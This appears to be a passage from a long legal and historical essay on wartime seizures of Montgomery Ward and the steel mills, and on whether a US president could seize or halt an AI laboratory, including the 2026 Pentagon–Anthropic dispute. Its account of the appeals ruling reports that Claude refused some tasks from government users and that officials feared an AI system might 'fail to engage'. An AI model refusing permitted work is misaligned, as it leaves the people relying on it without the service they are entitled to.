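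After October the Detroit employees had no easy way to collect. Judges had held that the Board's directives were unenforceable, the army was no longer running the stores, and the Board closed at the end of the year. Some employees may have been paid in part, but they probably never received the full $227.

Avery's wider campaign against the union also cost the company money. In 1943, Ward's sought an injunction against the union's weekly newspaper. According to TIME, a Chicago judge, Joseph Hermes, later ordered Ward's to pay the union $250,000 in damages for the injunction and $77,000 in lawyers' fees, the largest such award up to that time. The award was unrelated to the army's occupation, but the $327,000 total was about two-thirds of what Ward's held back from the army in 1945.

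### Did the seizures cause Ward's decline?

Ward's fell far behind its main competitor, Sears, Roebuck, after the war and closed in 2001. Ross, who writes a popular history blog, says the company never recovered from the seizures, partly because they made Avery so suspicious that he hoarded cash.

This is unlikely to be the main reason. Avery was already reluctant to expand in the mid-1930s, when he thought the economic recovery was too fragile. After 1945 he expected a depression like those after earlier wars, so he saved the company's money while Sears opened shops. By 1951 Sears did more than twice as much business as Montgomery Ward. The American Heritage Center attributes the decline to Avery's refusal to expand, and Lawyers, Guns & Money blames both his business decisions and his hostility to labour.

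The seizures may have made Avery gloomier, but there is little sign they damaged the business directly. Profits rose while the army was in the stores, and one company official doubted that customers had cared. If Avery did purge the managers who had worked for the army, Ward's lost some experienced people, but that was his choice. He retired in 1955, and the company lasted another 46 years under other managers, who must share responsibility for its failure.

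### The steel settlement

On 24 July 1952 Philip Murray of the steelworkers' union and Benjamin Fairless of United States Steel told President Truman that the union and six major companies had agreed on the main issues. Truman said in his *Statement by the President on the Settlement of the Steel Strike* (1952) that the union would meet the next morning to ratify the agreement. The Arizona Republic reported that the two sides expected a two-year contract, effective from 30 June, with wages open to renegotiation after a year.

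| | Government's proposals, spring 1952 | Companies' position | Settlement, July 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wages | Increases reaching 17½ cents by January 1953 | 16 cents, offered on 9 June | 16 cents on average |
| Wages and benefits together | About 26 cents, or 30 by the companies' count | About 25 cents by their own count | About 21 cents |
| Union membership | A modified union shop | No compulsory membership | New employees join unless they opt out in their first month |
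| Price of steel | A rise of close to $3 a ton | The wage board's terms would cost $12 a ton | A rise of $5.20 a ton |

The lower wage figure Truman gave in his April broadcast was an average for 1952, so it did not include the full effect of the later increases. The final terms were probably about 5 cents an hour cheaper than the wage board's, whether one uses the companies' estimates of the whole package or the lower estimates.

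The companies offered 16 cents on 9 June, a week into the strike, and eventually paid that amount, so wages cannot explain much of the six and a half weeks that the strike continued. In their advertisements, the companies blamed the union's demand for compulsory membership and said they would not help coerce anyone into joining. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1953) also treated union security as a major issue in the strike, along with wages.

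The compromise on membership was closer to the companies' position than to a full union shop. Employees who had not joined the union could stay out, and new employees had a few weeks to decline membership. The compromise resembled the rule Avery had fought at Ward's, which also gave workers a short time to opt out.

The companies received a price increase of $5.20 a ton, much less than the $12 that Truman had accused them of demanding. It was enough to cover the increase in their direct labour costs, which they had earlier estimated at about $5 a ton for a 25-cent package. They still had to absorb the indirect costs, but these were the most disputable part of their estimate because they depended on what suppliers would charge.

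### What the strike cost

The companies said that the strike stopped the production of 260,000 tons of steel a day, which comes to nearly 14 million tons over 53 days. They also said that about 600,000 steelworkers were losing $10 million in wages every working day. Over about 38 working days, that comes to around $380 million, or more than $600 per worker. The companies published these daily figures to turn the public and the strikers against the union, so they had no reason to understate them. But the wage figure works out to less than $17 a day per worker, which is believable.

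A raise of 16 cents an hour would bring a steelworker who worked 2,000 hours a year another $320 annually. At that rate, he needed about two years to recover the wages he lost during the strike, though he also gained better holiday pay and other benefits. If the union had accepted the offer of 9 June, he would have had the same raise after losing about a week's pay. He gave up the rest of the lost wages mainly to strengthen his union.

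Other people lost money as well. The Arizona Republic reported that another 35,000 car workers were being laid off as the strike ended, with Ford and Buick short of steel, and that the settlement would not bring everyone back to work at once. Iron ore miners had also been on strike, which left the mills less time to build up winter supplies before ice stopped ore shipments across the Great Lakes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the steel strike accounted for about two-fifths of all working days lost to strikes in the United States in 1952.

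### What the owner of a seized business can recover

Courts usually measure compensation for a temporary seizure by the property's rental value, meaning what someone would have paid to use it for that time. This works well enough for a warehouse but is harder to apply to a working business, which also has customers, a reputation and perhaps losses.

The Supreme Court dealt with the loss of customers in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949). The army had taken over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years to wash soldiers' clothes. The company had no other plant, so it had to stop serving the public. By five votes to four, the justices held that the government owed the company more than rent for the building and machines. Its delivery routes were valuable because customers were used to sending their washing to Kimball, and some would have found another laundry by the time the army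 left.

The government does not normally pay for this kind of value when it takes a building permanently, because the owner can move the business and keep the customers. Kimball could not sensibly buy a second laundry while it waited to get the first one back, because it did not know how long the army would stay. A temporary seizure can therefore entitle an owner to payment that a permanent one usually does not.

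*United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) dealt with operating losses. The government seized a coal company's mine in May 1943 to prevent a national strike and held it until October. It flew the American flag there, put up signs identifying the mine as United States property, and required the managers to act as its agents. The government's lawyers argued that this intrusion was too slight to count as a taking. The Supreme Court disagreed, again by five votes to four, and upheld an award of $2,241.26.

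The award covered wage payments that the War Labor Board had ordered and the government had made while it held the mine. It was a small part of the mine's losses in those months. Justice Black and three others thought the government should bear the losses of a business it runs, just as it may keep the profits. Justice Reed, who cast the fifth vote, would have made the government pay only for losses caused by its own operation of the mine. Because his vote was needed, an owner could not count on recovering losses that the business would have made anyway.

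Ward's withheld money from the army as compensation several years before either decision. *Pewee* would have supported its claim to compensation for the higher wages, since the Board had ordered the increases and the company had refused them. *Kimball* would have given much less support to its claim for lost goodwill, because the laundry's customers had to go elsewhere, while Ward's customers could still buy from the same shops. An AI laboratory would be more like Kimball if officials used all its computers for government work and its customers signed contracts with competitors.

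The steel companies probably had little to claim after they got their mills back. Their own managers had run the business, and the Supreme Court had stopped Sawyer from raising wages. *Pewee* showed that a seizure could require compensation even if it amounted to little more than flying a flag and changing the managers' titles. But the legality of the *Pewee* seizure was not in dispute, while the steel companies had just proved that theirs was illegal.

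### Did resistance pay?

Accepting the Board's terms would have cost Ward's little. Even the higher figure for the back pay was less than a quarter of one per cent of the company's annual sales, and it ended up paying the raises anyway. It had already spent 1943 under a contract with maintenance of membership, with no obvious harm to its business. By refusing, Ward's may have avoided much of the back pay, but it had to pay lawyers and lost control of important properties for almost ten months.

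The financial difference was therefore small and could have gone either way. But Avery was also trying to keep unions weak, as his company had done before the war. The Seventh Circuit had upheld findings in an earlier case that Montgomery Ward had coerced employees, refused to bargain with their union and illegally dismissed 52 people. Resisting served Avery's aim of keeping unions weak better than complying would have, because he was free of the Board's union rules by the end of 1945. This was largely because the war ended. If it had continued for another year, the army would probably have kept applying those rules in his stores.

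The steel companies' choice involved much more money. At Truman's figure of $19.50 profit a ton, the 14 million tons they lost would have earned them about $270 million. They could recover some of this later from customers who still needed steel, but they also had to maintain idle mills.

The July settlement was still better for the companies than the wage board's terms with a $3 price rise. They saved roughly $1 a ton in direct labour costs and received $2.20 more for each ton, a gain of about $3.20. At 260,000 tons a day, they would have needed nearly eleven months to make up $270 million. Price controls ended in the spring of 1953, and the companies could then have raised prices even if they had not fought for permission. This rough calculation suggests that resistance brought them little or no profit over the life of the contract.

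The steel companies gained a Supreme Court ruling that made it harder for a president to impose wages on them again. They also kept a full union shop out of the mills, which some executives considered a matter of principle. But they had won the ruling by 2 June, before most of their losses. If they had offered the July compromise on union membership along with the 16 cents on 9 June, they might have kept the ruling and avoided losing several weeks of production.

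## The legal power to seize or halt an AI laboratory today

In December 2026 an American president could probably make an AI laboratory put the government's orders ahead of other customers'. He would have much more trouble finding a statute that clearly let him seize the laboratory or order it to stop training. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models on his terms, but instead labelled the company a risk to the defence supply chain. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

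### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Title II of the Defense Production Act, the requisitioning power that Truman did not use in 1952, has gone. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) counts three surviving titles out of the original seven:

- Title I lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them first.
- Title III lets him pay companies to expand production, through loans, grants and purchase commitments.
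- Title VII lets him gather information from businesses and block certain corporate deals.

Presidents often use the Defense Production Act to spend money rather than to give orders. In October 2026, Trump invoked it to put $150 million into petrol and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

A laboratory has most to fear from Title I of the Defense Production Act. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a legal analysis published the day after Hegseth's threat, distinguishes two powers in Title I. The first lets the government get the same product as other customers, but sooner. Officials use this power regularly, including for software, and its legality is well established.

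The other power is much broader. The president may require any company to accept a contract if he finds it capable of the work. He may also distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. During the Korean War the government used this power to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. The government has rarely used it since, so a laboratory would have few court rulings to guide it.

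A laboratory could not easily argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all, because Title I covers services as well as goods. President Biden also used Title VII to require AI companies to report on their training, safety tests and model weights, in an order that President Trump later revoked. But requiring a company to report on its work is a much milder demand than requiring it to supply a product.

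It is unclear whether the government can make a company supply something it does not already sell. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that it can. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, thinks Congress would have had to grant this power clearly and did not. The Commerce Department's regulation normally lets a company reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, although the department can direct otherwise.

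The company could also cite the Supreme Court's recent ruling against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The justices relied on the major questions doctrine, under which judges are reluctant to read a vast power into an ambiguous statute. This argument is weaker here than against the tariffs, because Congress plainly intended the Defense Production Act to let presidents direct parts of the economy.

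Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on computers, but an executive might take the prison term seriously.

Title I does not mention ordering a company to stop work. A president could get close to a halt order by allocating most of a laboratory's computers to military work, which would leave too few to train a new model. He would need a real defence use for the computers. If they sat idle, the laboratory could argue that officials had shut it down without allocating anything. The government would presumably reply that preventing a dangerous model also promotes national defence, and that Congress let the president decide the extent of an allocation. No court seems to have considered that argument.

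Title I may not be available for long, because it expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed the Act's temporary provisions at least 53 times since 1950, but it let them lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. In September 2026 Congress moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December, in a law that also funds the government until then. The Senate passed that law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

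Congress needs to pass another funding law by 11 December to avoid a shutdown. Shutt and Miranda, in *GOP Congress faces funding deadline, farm bill by year’s end*, expect another stopgap because the parties have too little time to agree on full-year funding. A stopgap could easily extend the Act briefly again, as the last one did. But Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) also considers a partial shutdown possible, and the Act lapsed for weeks in the autumn of 2025.

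### The seizure clause of 1948

A president who wanted to seize the laboratory itself would probably use section 3816 of Title 50 of the United States Code, the clause of the Selective Service Act that Truman could have used against the steel companies. The clause does not depend on the Defense Production Act.

The clause lets the government seize a business that has not filled a compulsory order. The U.S. Congress listed the failures that count, such as missing the president's deadline or making goods of the wrong kind or quality. If the company and the government cannot agree on a price, the company must deliver anyway and the price is settled later. If it does not deliver, the president may take "immediate possession of any plant, mine, or other facility" the company has.

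The penalties are also harsher than under Title I. It is a felony for a company or any of its officers to refuse wilfully, punishable by up to three years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000.

Still, the clause fits an AI laboratory badly, because its opening words, as given in Justia's *Utilization of industry* (2019), allow orders only for "articles or materials". The government could call a copy of a model's weights an article, especially if the company delivered it on a disk. But most customers use a model over the internet while it runs on computers that the laboratory controls, which looks much more like a service. The laboratory's lawyers could point out that Congress mentioned services in the Defense Production Act but not in this clause.

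Congress must also have authorized the purchase of the articles "exclusively for the use of the armed forces" or for the Atomic Energy Commission. A laboratory could object that it sells the same model to banks and schoolchildren. The government could fairly answer that "exclusively" describes the purchases Congress authorized, not who else may buy the articles. Otherwise a company could avoid the clause by selling a few of its products to civilians.

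Another difficulty is that a laboratory may not own its computers. The president may seize a facility belonging to the company that failed to fill the order. If the laboratory rents its computers from a cloud company, seizing its offices would give officials the premises and perhaps passwords, but the computers would belong to a company that had not refused an order. The government could place a separate order with the cloud company, which would probably fill it.

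The president must also follow a procedure, which PolicyRisk's *Utilization of Industry* summarizes. He has to consult the National Security Resources Board, which no longer exists. If an order will cost more than $25 million, he has to notify the armed services committees of both houses and then wait through 60 days of congressional session. An order for a leading AI model might well cost more than that, but he could place a smaller one, since failing to fill even a small order can expose the whole plant to seizure.

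Under this clause, as reproduced on the federal law website CustomsMobile, a government agency operates the seized plant "for the production of such articles or materials" as the government requires. A president who seized a laboratory only to switch off its computers would therefore be doing the opposite of what the clause allows. A cautious official might avoid this objection by using the computers to run the model that the army had ordered and never starting a new training run, which a judge might find hard to distinguish from ordinary management.

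Congress wrote a separate provision in the same section for the steel industry. If a steel producer refuses to comply with it, the president can seize its plants through the Secretary of Defense, according to FindLaw's *Utilization of industry*. There is no similar provision for AI.

### The wartime clause in Title 10

Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces, contains another seizure power. The president may order products from a company and seize its plant if it does not comply, but only "in time of war or when war is imminent", as quoted in GovInfo's *Industrial mobilization*. CustomsMobile's *Industrial mobilization* showed this power still in the Code in July 2026.

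Government lawyers could point to the fighting with Iran in 2026 as evidence that the country is at war. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the administration had asked for $67 billion for operations there and Congress was arguing over how to respond to the prospect of more. A laboratory would argue that Congress had in mind a war large enough to require mobilizing industry. Neither reading is absurd, but a judge would probably be reluctant to tell a president that the country was not at war while its forces were fighting.

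The company's better argument is about the word "manufacture". According to OpenJurist's *Industrial mobilization*, the president may seize a plant that is equipped for manufacturing or could readily be converted to it. In the Montgomery Ward case, Judge Evans reasoned that "production" must mean more than "manufacture" and so could cover a mail-order house. The Title 10 seizure clause uses only "manufacture", so even Evans's broad reading would not obviously cover a company that trains models.

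The clause is in one respect more dangerous to a laboratory than the Defense Production Act, because it lets the president order products that a company usually makes or is "capable of" making. Anthropic is capable of training a version of its Claude model without restrictions on military use. If a model counts as a product, the government would have a better argument for demanding a new one in wartime under this clause than under Title I of that act. The clause does not mention ordering a company to stop work.

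### Where a challenge would be strong or weak

Justice Jackson thought a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized his action, less secure when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. Most actions a president might take against a laboratory could fall into more than one of these categories, because the statutes are so old that people disagree about what they authorize.

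| Government action | Probable category | The laboratory's case |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding priority for an existing model under Title I | Authorized | Weak |
| Demanding an existing model without the company's limits on its use | Authorized, if the limits are only terms of sale | Arguable |
| Demanding a retrained model under Title I | Authorized only on a broad reading | Fairly strong |
| Moving computers from training to military work under Title I | Authorized, if the military work is real | Weak at first, stronger if the machines stand idle |
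| Seizing the laboratory under section 3816 after it refuses an order | Authorized, if a model is an article | Fairly strong on the wording, weak on the Constitution |
| Seizing the laboratory under Title 10 | Authorized only in or close to war | Strong in peacetime, arguable in wartime |
| Ordering a halt to training without a statute | Congress is silent or opposed | Fairly strong |

The last row is the hardest to judge. The steel companies could show that Congress had considered emergency seizures in 1947 and voted them down. A laboratory has no comparable evidence today. If Congress voted down the 2026 bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous AI systems, the laboratory could make the same argument, but a bill that never reached a vote would be much weaker evidence.

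Justice Clark's 1952 opinion also poses a risk to a laboratory. He thought a president could act in a grave emergency if Congress had set no procedure for handling it, and Congress has set none for stopping the training of a dangerous model. If the danger were real and immediate, a judge who agreed with Clark might accept a halt order that no statute authorized. The laboratory's best reply would be that officials who can draft an order in time can usually ask Congress first.

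### The ultimatum to Anthropic

The government and Anthropic had agreed that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put a standard term allowing "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts within 180 days. On Tuesday 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said he might invoke the Defense Production Act if Anthropic refused.

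He could have been making either of two demands, which Rozenshtein thinks raise quite different legal questions. The milder demand was for the existing Claude without the contractual limits. The government could argue that this was the same model, with the same weights, sold on new terms, and that the Act lets the president attach conditions when he allocates a service. Anthropic could argue that the limits were part of what it sold and that it offered nobody Claude without them.

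The Commerce Department's regulation gives Anthropic some support, since it normally lets a company turn down a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. But the department can override this rule too. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government, and he was probably right, because otherwise a company could defeat a compulsory order by writing its objections into its standard contract.

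The harsher demand would have been for Anthropic to retrain Claude not to refuse. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, though the government could reply that the Defense Production Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York refused to help because Congress had chosen not to give the courts that authority. The Pentagon would have started from a stronger position than the FBI, which was relying on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that gives judges no power of their own to compel production.

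Forced retraining would also have let Anthropic argue that the government was violating its right to free speech. If choosing how a model answers is like editing a newspaper, the government would be making the company express views it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated some automated selection of content as protected speech, but several justices questioned how far this principle extends. Anthropic could usefully have added this argument to others, but depending on it would have been risky.

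If Hegseth had issued an order, Anthropic would most likely have complied under protest and asked a judge for a temporary restraining order, according to Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI. The steel companies did the same in 1952. This would be harder for a laboratory ordered to hand over its weights, because a later victory in court could not undo the copying.

Hegseth may have hoped he would never have to issue the order. Other AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too, which left Anthropic isolated. Baker has observed that the government can sometimes get a result merely because it might have a power, without using it. In this case, Anthropic still refused.

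### What Hegseth did instead

Hegseth had threatened to make Anthropic work for the military, but after the talks broke down, he instead kept the military and its suppliers from using the company's products. In March the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which allowed it to forbid contractors and subcontractors to use those products. Neither of the lawsuits that followed was about an order under the Defense Production Act.

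The two policies are hard to reconcile. As Rozenshtein pointed out while both were still threats, an order under the Act would have been based on the view that Claude was essential to national defence, while the designation was based on the view that Claude was a danger to it.

The designation was closer to the withdrawal of government contracts that Roosevelt authorized in 1943 against companies that defied the War Labor Board. Anthropic could sue over an action the government had already taken, whereas United States Gypsum had sued over a threat.

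### Two courts, two results

The government made the designation under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge it in a different court for each. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the designation under section 3252 of Title 10 was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about how the military should use AI. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that she granted a permanent injunction.

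The court of appeals in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The case concerned a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic argued that this Act required the government to show malicious intent, and Hegseth had not claimed to find any. The majority thought the Act required only that a supplier might deny, disrupt or limit something the military needed, whatever its intent.

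Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Claude had refused some tasks from government users, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. Since Anthropic could enforce its contract through training, Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

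Some of this evidence was thin. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could tamper with the government's version of Claude after delivery. The majority relied instead on the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, which is true of almost any software supplier. Still, judges rarely second-guess a defence secretary about what might go wrong with a weapon, and a laboratory should not expect them to do so with AI.

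The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments. The Pentagon had promptly told the company what it was doing and why, and had given it a chance to respond. On free speech, Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI policy. Lin had found retaliation in the same dispute. The two rulings involve different statutes, so both can stand, but they give very different accounts of why the government acted.

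Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress passed the Act to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk "being designated a national security threat".

Her reading seems closer to what Congress had in mind, but the majority's controls for now, so government contractors must still treat the designation as binding. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported on the day of the ruling that Anthropic was contesting the designation, and by mid-November the company had also challenged the ruling.

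Anthropic lost business through the designation, but it kept its offices, its weights and its other customers. The judges in Washington decided only that the Pentagon could refuse to buy from the company and could make its contractors do the same. The ruling would be a weak precedent for a seizure, because a government normally has wide freedom to choose its suppliers and much less freedom to take their property. The ruling's account of the danger would be more useful to the government, since a lawyer defending a takeover could quote it to argue that whoever trains a model may be able to control a weapon.

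### Arguments about public control

Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research, welcomed the September ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". He was defending the exclusion of a supplier, but his reasoning could also support a takeover. If the armed forces came to depend on a model that only one company could make, they could not avoid that company's influence by refusing to buy the model. Supporters of a takeover can also argue that a company racing its competitors should not be the only judge of whether its next model is too dangerous to train.

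One objection is that nobody has decided what the government should do with a laboratory it took over. Rozenshtein argued that Congress should set the rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and thought Anthropic would be much more comfortable selling to the military if Congress did. A takeover would leave those rules to whoever held office. In 1952, Justice Douglas had the same worry about Truman's successors.

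In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have stretched the idea of national defence and that the Act has become a general tool for intervening in the economy. He mainly criticises subsidies, which are very different from seizure, but a president who can call petrol prices a matter of national defence could easily say the same about AI.

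The government could also become a part-owner of an AI laboratory by agreement. In August 2025 it acquired about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, and Trump said he hoped to make many more such deals. An equity stake would be easier to defend in court than a seizure, because a company that has agreed to sell shares cannot easily claim that the government took them. It would also give the government less control, since a shareholder with a tenth of the votes cannot order a laboratory to stop training. But a laboratory that depends on the government for contracts and export licences might still give weight to its wishes.

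Such deals may soon face closer scrutiny. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. Legal 500 reports that they have promised to examine the Pentagon's contracting decisions and investments from Trump's first two years.

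## Managers and staff of an AI laboratory under a takeover or a halt order

Roosevelt and Truman seized companies to keep people working. An official who enforces a halt order wants them to stop, which takes much less help. He mainly has to find the right computers and make sure nobody is training a model on them. He doesn't need people who can buy stock for a chain of shops or managers who understand blast furnaces. A government that took over an AI laboratory would face the problem General Byron had at Montgomery Ward, probably in a worse form, because much of what the researchers know has never been written down and they can easily find jobs elsewhere.

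### What officials would have to control

| | Ward's warehouse | Steel mill | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must hold | The building and the goods | Furnaces, rolling mills, stocks of ore and coal | Offices, model weights, and computers that may belong to another company |
| Records they need | Stock lists, payrolls, customers' accounts | Orders, payrolls, production schedules | Code, training data, results of past experiments |
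| What someone could copy | Little of value | Trade secrets | The main product, the model weights |
| Whose knowledge keeps it running | Managers and buyers | Engineers and furnace crews | Engineers for an existing model, researchers for a better one |
| How to stop it | Lock the doors | Cool the furnaces carefully | End the training run and check that it does not restart |

The army could control a warehouse by occupying it. Occupying a laboratory that rents its computers would not be enough to control it, but officials might get what they wanted from the computers' owner without entering the laboratory. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators" of AI, and points to Amazon's part in the government's June 2026 order restricting two Anthropic models. Fortune (2026) also traces that order to a warning from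 Amazon.

Stopping a training run also does less damage than stopping a steel mill, because laboratories save copies of a model's weights during training and can later resume from the last copy. But a company could restart training as easily as it stopped, so officials must keep checking that it is obeying the halt order.

Officials would still need people inside the laboratory to check compliance with a halt order. They would have to decide whether the order covered small experiments, safety tests or adjustments to a finished model, and then find out which of these the computers were running. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators, such as the research nonprofit METR, access like an employee's to verify the company's safety commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues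 that laboratories have not given evaluators everything this promise implied, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators with incomplete access could probably still confirm that a large training run had stopped, because it uses a great many computers, but they might miss smaller work.

### What the researchers know

The best case that a takeover would fail is in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a leading laboratory. He grants that laboratories resemble steel mills in some ways, since both use a great deal of capital and energy to turn raw material into something the rest of the economy depends on. But he says there is no reliable recipe for a better model. Experiments succeed for reasons nobody can explain, and expensive training runs disappoint. The few researchers who can work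 out what went wrong each know a different part of the process, and officials could not seize that knowledge as they could the code and data.

Jhallard imagines the government forcing a laboratory to remove a model's refusals to do military work. The laboratory delivers the new model, but takes twice as long as usual because people stop working late and start writing paperwork to protect themselves. Three or four important people leave within a month, beginning with senior researchers in alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, and managers have to reorganize several teams. Investors then worry that the government might requisition the technology, and the laboratory has trouble paying for the computing it has committed to buy. The government rescues it in return for board seats, and ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

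Jhallard invented these events, and as a former employee he may be inclined to think that employees are hard to replace. But the army had a similar experience when it brought new managers into Air Associates, the aircraft-parts company. Jhallard also points to Meta, which hired researchers from its competitors for tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up with the leading American laboratories when he wrote in 2026.

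How much it matters if staff leave depends on what the government wants. To run an existing model, it would need engineers to keep the computers working, and it could probably find them. But Jhallard thinks such a model would lose its lead within about three months, and within a year might be worse than what hobbyists could run at home. A government that wanted the best model every year would need the researchers. If it only wanted training to stop, their departure would hardly matter and might help. Jhallard says that regulation is good at slowing companies down and bad at making them more capable.

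The researchers may also become less necessary. Laboratories are trying to automate as much of their own work as possible, and jhallard expects power inside them to move towards a small group of executives. He contrasts a laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research. Officials could control the automated laboratory much more easily, since they know how to put pressure on executives. It would be more like a steel company in 1952, which Sawyer could run through its president.

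There is some evidence of such a change. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of this to help from AI (*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Associated Press, carried by WPXI). But faster progress doesn't prove that the company needs fewer good researchers. If each can now direct more work, losing one may set the company back more than before.

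### Would the staff stay?

California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so researchers there can move freely between laboratories. jhallard says many of the most important researchers are already rich, so money would not keep them in a job they had come to dislike. The government has more influence over those who work on visas. It could renew visas slowly for one laboratory and quickly for another, but that would be a clumsy way to keep a particular team together.

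OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how quickly they could organize. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. He returned less than a week after his dismissal, under a mostly new board.

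A government that removed a laboratory's chief executive might face the same threat, but the comparison has limits. OpenAI's employees could have moved together to another employer, and many stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares. They opposed a few directors who could not fine or prosecute anyone. They never had to leave, so nobody knows how many would have.

Since then some employees have become more worried about what they are building. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, said Coxon was right and put that risk above 10 per cent within ten years. Trent regards such warnings as marketing, but Coxon gave up a job when making this one. Employees of AI companies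 also signed a 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei linked to in his September essay.

Some people unwilling to be named share the concern. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who thought the gap between the models' power and people's control over them was growing dangerously fast. According to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, some researchers wanted the companies to pause training, while managers worried about falling behind competitors. Two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff, and nobody has published how many would support a halt. Signing a letter about the whole industry is also easier than accepting an order that stops one's own project.

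Still, officials enforcing a halt order could expect some of the laboratory's staff to sympathize with them, as Ward's strikers did with the army. They could not count on keeping that sympathy after a takeover, because the alignment researchers most likely to welcome a pause are also the people jhallard expects to leave first if the government starts changing how a model behaves.

If a halt order covered only one laboratory, researchers who wanted to keep training models could join a competitor and take what they knew with them. The government would stop one training run but strengthen another company. If the order covered every American laboratory, these researchers would have fewer places to go, though some might move abroad.

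### Reasons to accept a halt order

Anthropic has asked for more government power over AI companies, including itself. In June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block the release of dangerous models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New*. In October the company told California's governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block them, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (2026).

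On 30 November, Amodei extended the idea to training. His outline for a federal law would block the training or release of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security, WPXI reports. He stops well short of supporting a general halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though it says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find that out.

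Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment. It also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the field before using it in research to improve later ones. A short halt order might therefore require little more than the company was already doing.

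A laboratory that won't stop alone for fear of its competitors might even welcome an order that stopped every laboratory. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company had hoped such commitments would lead to legislation or a treaty, but they had not. Laboratories cannot easily arrange a joint halt themselves because, as Amodei noted in September, some kinds of coordination between companies raise legal problems and need the government's support.

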